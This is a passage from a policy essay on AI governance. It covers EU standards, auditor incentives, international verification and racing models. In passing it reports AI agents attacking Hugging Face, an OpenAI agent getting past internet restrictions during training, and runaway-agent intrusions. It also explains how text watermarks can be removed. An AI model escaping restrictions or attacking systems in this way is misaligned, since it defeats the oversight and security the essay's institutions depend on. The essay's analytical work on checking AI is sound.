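Other important standards are still drafts. The table uses listings from the German standards body, DIN (2026), and from a standards retailer, iTeh Standards (*prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*).

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
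|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry in Germany closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Reached the enquiry stage in May, eight months late; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic record-keeping) | Reached the enquiry stage in May, 15 months late; publication listed for May 2027 |

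In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to speed up the work by asking for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well, with comments held over for the next version. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, but going by the listed dates, at least the cybersecurity and logging standards will be late.

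The delays led the EU to postpone the law's high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying their start to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. Duties for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

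Fixed dates seem the better choice, because under the Commission's proposal, companies with experts on the drafting committee could have postponed their own legal duties by drafting slowly. But the fixed dates leave companies little time to prepare. A logging standard published in May 2027 would give them about six months to adopt it, minus the Commission's review time.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

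The Commission's 2025 request covers only high-risk systems. Article 40 would also allow standards for general-purpose models, but for now their providers have a voluntary code of practice. They can rely on it to show that they meet their duties if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The 2026 regulation notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so the regulator does not have to assume that a company following the code complies.

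Parts of the code are also far from being tests. Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk, requires companies to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". An auditor can easily confirm that somebody is in charge of assurance, but nobody has a comparable pass mark for a healthy culture. The commitment needed enough explanation to fill a separate European Commission report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which provides a legal analysis of the wording, a comparison with practice in other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

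### ISO and NIST

In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI. Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they follow it. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because it rests on a different idea of risk. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its own objectives, while the AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company that sells a benefits system faces little risk if the system wrongly rejects applicants who never complain, even though those applicants lose their income.

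The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the testing body CAISI, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, which makes the framework easy to adapt to almost any company, but a company can follow it without achieving any particular test result.

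### Watermarking, where the law came before the tools

Reuel and Bucknall cite documents from the White House, the G7, the British government and the EU that discussed watermarking in 2023 and 2024. Policymakers wanted a reliable way to identify AI-generated content, but researchers were already finding reasons to doubt that this was possible, especially for text.

In a simple text watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green words. A person who does not know the key uses green words about half the time. If 140 of the 200 words in a passage are green, the detector can be confident that the passage is marked, because chance would produce at least that many in only about 1 passage in 100 million. If someone who does not know the key then replaces half of the words, the passage has about 120 green words, and chance alone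 produces at least that many in roughly 1 passage in 350. To catch the reworded passage, a detector would have to be so lenient that it wrongly flagged thousands of every million human-written passages.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without knowing the key. The attacker needs one program that makes small random changes and another that checks whether the result is still good. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all equally good texts, and a detector can't flag most of those without also flagging human writing. Watermarks therefore offer little protection against a determined fraudster, but they can still be useful because most people who share AI-generated pictures don't try to hide their origin.

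Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. This qualification leaves open how much cropping or rewording a mark must survive. Deployers, the businesses that use AI systems, must also visibly label deepfakes, which takes no special technology.

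These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has published non-binding guidelines, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. If the Commission finds a marking code inadequate, it can impose common rules.

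Engineers could already write a proper test for image watermarks. It might list common edits, such as cropping and compression, and require that the watermark survive 300 of them chosen at random. For text watermarks, a passing score low enough for companies to meet would give the public little assurance.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission replied with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey is weak evidence of balance. The Commission admits it holds no official statistics, and the committee's membership list does not show who employs each expert. "Independents" may include consultants with corporate clients, and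 a headcount doesn't show who has time to write the drafts.

The Commission's better replies are that translating law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisory groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Other interests also hold some influential positions. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds.

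Outsiders cannot check either side's account. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the committee's agendas, minutes and membership are not public. The code of conduct for experts also restricts them from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission argues that drafts are not yet law and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards (the German draft on risk management costs at least €173.40).

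On 27 November, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026). Publishing the experts' affiliations would be a sensible start, because it would not exclude anyone or give away text that the standards bodies sell.

### Methods that go out of date

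AI tests become outdated quickly, and a standard that prescribes a particular test may keep companies using it after better ones exist. The Commission's checklist adds to this risk, because the easiest way to make a test reproducible is to fix its questions, and developers can then train their systems on those questions.

The AI Act is a poor example for defenders of standards, who argue that standards are easier to revise than laws. Parliament and the Council amended the Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes, while the draft standard on logging reached its public enquiry 15 months late. European standards are voluntary, so a company with a better method may use it, but a small company without many lawyers will probably follow the standard anyway.

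A standard can avoid much of the problem by specifying what a company has to show and leaving the method open. For example, it could require evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent on recent applications the developer has not seen. The test would then use new applications every year with the same pass mark.

### Value judgements in technical documents

CEN and CENELEC have to make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. The 1 per cent limit in the benefits example is one of these broader choices. If the limit appeared in a long technical document that costs money to read, few of the people it affected would learn that someone had chosen it.

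The draft standard on risk management avoids the problem in an unsatisfying way. According to DIN, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. The committee avoids imposing its own values but leaves the decision to companies that save money by being lenient. One provider of benefits software could choose a limit of 1 per cent and another 5 per cent, and both would have set a criterion.

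The Commission replies that it instructs drafters, in its checklist, not to interpret legal requirements, and that Parliament and national governments can object to a standard they consider too weak. These safeguards should catch a standard that contradicts the law. They are less useful when the law's only criterion is "appropriate", because reviewers have nothing definite to compare the standard's number with. In the benefits example, the minister responsible could set the limit publicly and answer for it, and the committee could then work out how many tests are needed to check it.

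## Designing the institutions that check and enforce

A pass mark has no effect until somebody runs the test, decides what the result means and acts on a failure. Designing institutions means assigning these jobs to people with the information, money and motive to do them properly.

In the benefits example, the developer knows the most about how its system fails, but could lose a contract by admitting those failures. An outside tester has less to lose, but sees only what the developer shows. A regulator can impose fines, but may have no staff who can run the test. Whoever designs the institution has to decide who collects the evidence, who judges it, who pays and who can punish, given what each party would gain by cheating.

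It often helps to have separate bodies check and enforce. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline. Pilots and mechanics have less to fear from an investigator who cannot punish them, so they may speak more freely. The drawback is that the investigator cannot force changes if the other agency ignores its findings.

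### California's law and the White House accord

Under California's SB 53, the developer supplies most of the evidence. It must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. As signed in 2025, the law does not require an outside audit, though large developers must describe how they use outside assessors. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

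The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes an outside checker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it is one page long and not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

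| Job | SB 53, as signed | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | The developer, and employees who report dangers | The developer's own monitoring and internal team |
| Choosing an outside assessor | The developer, if it uses one | The developer |
| Judging the evidence | The state's Attorney General, then a court | The outside assessor and the board committee |
| Punishing a failure | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Nobody, by law |

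California thus has a penalty but does not require an outside check, while the accord has only the check. California's penalty is also small. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's revenue.

A company could link the two arrangements by itself. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework, so a signatory that wrote the accord's outside audit into its framework would be legally bound to undergo it. The company could remove the promise later, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

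### When the audited company pays the auditor

Both arrangements let the developer choose its assessor, and an assessor who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from one AI developer, expects to keep the client for five more years, and then finds a serious flaw. If a harsh report carries a 40 per cent chance of losing the client, it costs the firm $4 million on average. Staying silent costs the firm only $1.5 million on average if there is a 5 per cent chance that someone exposes the flaw and the firm loses $30 million as a result.

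These figures are invented, but accounting has had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had a committee of independent directors hire the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

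The accord's board committee resembles part of that reform, but the accord has no equivalent of the public board that checks the auditors. Independent directors are further from the engineers than the chief executive is, but they still answer to the company's owners, who may also prefer a clean report.

The conflict of interest is worse in one respect for frontier AI evaluators, because each has perhaps half a dozen possible clients and may depend on two. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one.

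Each remedy changes a different number in the example:

- If a public body assigns the auditor for a single fixed term, a harsh report no longer risks the $10 million of future profit.
- If inspectors repeat some audits at random and raise the chance of exposure from 5 to 20 per cent, silence costs $6 million on average and honesty becomes the cheaper choice.
- If developers pay into a common fund that pays auditors a set fee, no developer can reward a lenient auditor with a higher one.

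Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a package of this kind in Gujarat, India, where plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. They worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and independent teams repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

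Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true share was about 59 per cent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. This is unusually good evidence, although the researchers changed several rules at once and so could not fully separate their effects.

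Repeat audits and random assignment of auditors transfer only partly to AI. Repeat audits expose a dishonest auditor when two honest ones would get nearly the same reading, as they usually do when measuring smoke from a chimney. METR's three time horizons for one model show how far apart honest readings of an AI system can be. A regulator could sensibly start repeat audits with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or switched off a monitor. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors, and only a handful of groups can currently test a frontier model well.

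Some evaluators avoid the conflict of interest by refusing payment, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Public funding has its own risks, since a government that wants its national companies to win a race may not want a harsh auditor either. A legal right of access, combined with funding that neither the company nor a minister can cut after a bad report, would address more of the problem than only changing who pays.

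### Inspectors, certificates and coalitions

International proposals involve the same choices, but there is no government above the parties to settle disputes or collect fines. Most proposals follow one of three models.

The best-known design is an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's inspectors compare a country's declared stocks of nuclear material with what they find on site. Its board of member states judges whether the country has complied and can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The member states fund the agency.

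An AI version of nuclear inspections would count chips instead of plutonium and check what the chips were being used for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents this as fairly easy. Companies already keep logs of their computing jobs, so inspectors could get read-only access to these logs and to internal messages, question staff, examine hardware and use AI to search the records. A national inspector could do all this, but an inspector from a rival country could use the same access to copy the model.

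In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting each company. National regulators would oversee their own companies, and the organisation would check whether the regulators did so to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions AI inputs such as chips.

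Air travel already works somewhat like this. The American aviation authority assesses foreign regulators, not each foreign airline, and airlines from a country with a failing regulator cannot start new routes to the United States. Certification needs less intrusive verification than an inspection agency because outside assessors mostly examine the regulator's laws, staff and case files. That is adequate when a government is careless or underfunded, but it fails when the government itself wants to cheat, since the regulator would help hide the evidence.

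The third model is a coalition led by the United States and China, proposed in MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025. MIRI compares it to a defensive military alliance. By that analogy, members would treat an attempt to build superintelligence anywhere as a threat to all of them and would respond together. Countries outside the coalition would therefore also face pressure, which they might escape under a treaty that binds only its signatories.

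| Model | Who collects the evidence | How members punish | What it needs from verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | International inspectors | Report to a political body, then sanctions | A full count of chips, and checks that protect secrets |
| Certified jurisdictions | National regulators, whom an international body reviews | Restrict trade and chip sales | Evidence that each regulator is competent and honest |
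| MIRI's coalition | Members, through chip tracking and checks on chip use | Joint action, including against outsiders | All that an agency needs, plus early detection in countries that refuse access |

The coalition needs the most from verification because a mistake would do the most harm. Allies who wrongly believe a rival is close to superintelligence might attack it, whereas an agency that wrongly suspects a country can ask for another inspection. The allies would also be judging outsiders from satellite images and intelligence, without taps or sealed rooms.

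Trade restrictions work best on countries that import chips, and would put little pressure on the United States or, increasingly, China. Security Council sanctions have the same weakness, because both countries can veto them. Any of the three models could discipline smaller states, but each would depend on the United States and China choosing to keep their promises to each other.

An essay in War on the Rocks combines parts of these models. National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and, if something looked wrong, ask for "managed access", a limited inspection on agreed terms. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and its consequences. Agreeing on this early deserves more attention than it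 usually gets, because governments that first discuss punishment during a crisis will argue about both the evidence and the penalty.

None of the models could yet rely on full checks. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project were already verifiable, because a joint institution shows its members how it uses their contributions. A shared laboratory might therefore be possible sooner than an inspection agency, but it would not stop anyone from running a second laboratory in secret.

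### What rivals gain by cheating

Researchers disagree about how strong the temptation to cheat would be. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries choose whether to pause or advance their AI programmes until the next public review. Each would rather both paused than both advanced. But without monitoring they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance.

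Others see a trust dilemma, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They argue that racing is so likely to end in war or loss of control that a rational country would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. Institutions would then only need to provide reassurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes cheating more attractive, because a country that knows its rival has stopped can overtake it, so the institution has to detect cheating and bring about some penalty. Since nobody knows how governments will rate the danger when the time comes, it seems prudent to design for the prisoner's dilemma, which is the harder case.

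Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon modelled a version of that case in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). In their model, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and neither can directly observe whether the other is complying.

In the model's first stage, each country chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, the countries interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period every country complies, races openly or cheats in secret.

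RAND's main result is that a country can make its promises credible by overseeing its own companies. Beijing might ask Washington whether a private laboratory in Texas has started a forbidden training run. Without a register of large clusters and the right to inspect them, Washington may not know, so even an honest "no" would give Beijing little assurance. RAND therefore recommends that countries treat compute registries, licences, facility audits and incident reports as part of their security, because these produce the evidence a rival would want to see.

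Either country can prevent an agreement by staying opaque. RAND finds that feasibility depends on the rival for whom transparency is more burdensome, and suggests helping that rival with technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms. Two countries that both want an agreement can still fail to reach one if they doubt each other, because neither will take on the burden of opening up its industry if it expects the other to stay closed.

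Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating in the model, since a country that causes a disaster may suffer from it too. It doesn't deter a country that cheats to reach AGI first, so detection is still necessary. Detection becomes a weaker deterrent when AGI seems near, because little time remains to punish cheating.

### Why the threat weakens near the end

A small calculation, using invented numbers rather than RAND's, can show how this happens. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 unit more to each country in every period than an open race. A country that cheats gains an extra 5 units at once. Its rival detects the cheating with probability 0.5, and if it does, restraint ends for good. After each period, the game continues with probability *c*, the probability that AGI has not arrived.

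The expected number of future periods is *c*/(1 − *c*), and each is worth 1 unit. Restraint therefore holds if

0.5 × *c*/(1 − *c*) ≥ 5

When *c* is 0.95, a country can expect 19 more periods. Cheating puts half of their value at risk, an expected loss of 9.5 units, which is more than the gain of 5. If the countries expect AGI sooner, so that *c* is 0.90, and nothing else changes, a country can expect only nine more periods. The expected loss is then 4.5 units, so a country gains more than it loses by cheating.

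This is the single-round deterrence condition described earlier, with the loss of future benefits as the penalty for being caught. A shorter future makes that penalty smaller, but better detection can make up for this, up to a point.

| Chance that the game continues | Expected future periods | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 56% |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 88% |
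| 0.80 | 4 | Not achievable |

In the 0.90 case, a country could make its promise believable again by opening its industry enough to raise its rival's chance of catching it cheating from 50 to 60 per cent. In the 0.80 case, even perfect detection would not make the promise believable, because the whole future of the agreement is worth less than the gain from cheating.

RAND proposes tying what countries receive after AGI to how they behaved before it. For example, a country that had kept its promises might receive a guaranteed share of the benefits, which it might lose if caught cheating. In the 0.80 case, if the probability of detection is 0.5, a penalty worth 6 units that still applied after AGI arrived would be just enough to deter cheating. But a country with AGI might be strong enough to ignore the bargain. RAND recommends developing these arrangements early, while ordinary punishment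 can still reinforce them.

The result depends on what leaders believe about AGI. If they wrongly think it is six months away, an agreement could collapse as easily as if they were right. The model also assumes that each country acts as a single decision-maker that knows its own payoffs, which no real government fully does. The model is better evidence about which conditions matter than about how likely countries are to show restraint.

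Designers also have to decide whether the institution should only detect cheating or also prevent it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that could enforce agreed limits themselves. A country can leave an agreement more suddenly if the agreement relies on verification alone, but its rival can respond just as fast, which reduces the advantage of leaving first. According to the paper, the most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. By that measure, an institution that reports a violation within days could be better than a more powerful one that takes a year to act.

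### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of this thinking comes from nuclear arms control, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for doubting that it transfers. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives, because the threat of retaliation restrains its rival. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

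where π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage if it fails and *I* is the cost of acting. If π is 0.8 and *I* is 1, the prize has to be worth 3.75 when *D* is 10, and 26.25 when *D* is 100. The worse the war would be, the safer the standoff.

In the paper's model of an AGI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so nobody can retaliate. Waiting also doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. The prospect of greater damage therefore doesn't make anyone more cautious.

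RAND's conclusion is less bleak because fear deters at least some cheating in its model. The two results differ largely over what happens if one country waits. Holding back protects nobody if the rival will race anyway, but if the rival would also have held back, a country that cheats increases the danger to itself. An institution that showed each side that the other had stopped would move them towards the second situation. The claim that a winner would dominate completely is also an assumption, and a country that expected to lose might use its nuclear weapons before the race was over.

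The IAEA's record is a mixed precedent. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Undeclared data centres pose the same problem for AI inspectors. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in 1992 and the agency reported the country to the Security Council the next year, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Better verification would not have prevented this, because the countries that could have stopped North Korea did not agree on what to do.

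Nuclear inspectors also have a stable quantity to look for, because physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one. By contrast, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so an AI agency would need the power to revise its own limits, which governments rarely like to delegate.

A closer precedent for the United States and China is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The Americans and Soviets inspected each other directly, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Harack and colleagues cite the treaty as an agreement that new verification methods made possible. It had no outside judge, and the only real punishment was to leave, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI agreement between two rivals would probably work similarly.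 It could still borrow inspectors and methods from an international body, but each government would decide for itself whether to respond to a violation.

### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American government calls the technology "super intelligence".

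An incident channel is a limited check because each country would rely on the other to report honestly. Most of its details are also missing. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the real questions are whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted on 17 November 2026 that public statements did not settle who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

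Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds leaves much the same record as one who studies it for an hour.

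Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent had said before the summit that he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them would help each country check its own companies but would not let either country check the other.

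Experts who spoke to reporters expected little more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to rule out an international inspection agency while he is president.

Even the planned US-China incident channel depends on domestic institutions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. This is a small-scale example of RAND's argument. California already requires such reports, but they go to a state office, and the federal government can't warn China about incidents that aren't reported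 to it.

The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress. Technical staff could begin with a much narrower question, such as how to show that an intrusion came from a runaway AI agent rather than a government. After the OpenAI incidents, both countries have a practical reason to want an answer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

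## The argument for technical governance alongside alignment research

The institutions described above all depend on tests and monitoring tools, many of which nobody has finished building. The money and some of the people needed to build them could go to alignment research instead. The argument for doing both has five premises:

1. Developers who compete may leave safety methods unused, or use them to go faster without becoming any safer.
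2. Rules or agreements can change this only if someone can measure and check compliance.
3. The tools for doing so are missing or immature.
4. They take years to build, so researchers must start before governments demand them.
5. Building them takes people with technical training.

### How developers can spend a safety advance on performance

Even if researchers found a cheap way to make AI models safer and every company adopted it, the models could still end up as dangerous as before. The political scientist Robert Trager explained why in a talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (2025). Developers often have to give up some performance to gain safety, for example by testing a model for longer before they sell it. Trager draws this trade-off as a curve, and competing developers settle somewhere on it. A safety discovery shifts the curve so that each level of performance becomes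 less risky, but developers can then move along the new curve towards higher performance and more risk.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two companies compete for a prize worth 1 and choose performance levels *p* and *q*. The first company wins with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability *hp*, which destroys the prize. Its expected payoff is therefore

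*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *hp*)

The company's best choice of *p* satisfies *q*(1 − *hp*) = *hp*(*p* + *q*). The two companies are alike, so *p* = *q* and *hp* = 1/3. Each accepts a one-in-three risk of disaster, whatever the value of *h*. If a discovery halves *h*, both companies double their performance and the risk stays the same.

The exact cancellation is specific to this formula. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) worked with the group Modeling Cooperation to release *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive version of a fuller model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* compares the effect to drivers who take more risks because they wear seat belts. The extra risk usually cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts, but among competing companies it can cancel the whole benefit of a safety improvement, because a company that takes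 more risk may take business from its rivals.

Safety research reduces risk more when companies cannot respond by going faster. Suppose *h* is 1/30, so that each company chooses a performance of 10, and a shortage of chips limits both to 15. If *h* is halved, both companies speed up to the limit, and the risk falls only from 33 to 25 per cent. Halving *h* again reduces the risk to 12.5 per cent, because neither company can go any faster. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies are reckless, since reckless companies already perform as well as they can. The model leaves out safety research that raises the limit, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came partly from alignment researchers and made chatbots good enough to sell.

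Some developers may also ignore a safety method. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

There is less experimental evidence than theory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race each other. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported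 neither prediction. An exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so, and that players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

This pattern fits Trager's account, but the experiment included only racing pairs, so it cannot show how people would behave without a rival. Competition can also favour safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and the commercial benefits of a reliable product may change the outcome.

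### The dropped pledge and the pauses of 2026

From 2023 Anthropic had a policy of not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now argues in the policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

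The change was smaller than it first appeared. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger protection against theft by foreign states to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still lists its recommendations for the industry in a separate section.

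The episode supports the claim about competition, since a company with an unusual interest in safety cited its rivals as the reason for promising less. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company that simply wanted to keep going could give the same reason.

A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their work without an agreement with rivals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation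 and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests.

These decisions show that competitors sometimes give up speed for safety. But the companies were mostly reacting to intrusions by their own systems, which had exposed the companies to investigations and bad publicity. Competition is more likely to weaken precautions against harms that have not happened yet and would fall mainly on other people. The public also had to rely mostly on the companies' own statements about what they had stopped.

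### Why promises need checking

Suppose the two companies in the example agree to halve their performance, which reduces the risk to one in six. Each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.42, so both would want to sign the agreement. But each would also have a reason to break it, because a company that secretly chose its best response to a rival that kept to it would get 0.45, leaving the rival with 0.31.

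Trager argues that developers can stay at a safer point on the curve if verification assures them that others are doing the same. He wants cloud companies to help regulators check their customers, much as banks do, and he wants verification methods that work on systems in another country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also make verification a key part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the MIRI draft discussed earlier, because the parties do not trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models two firms that share the risk of disaster and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

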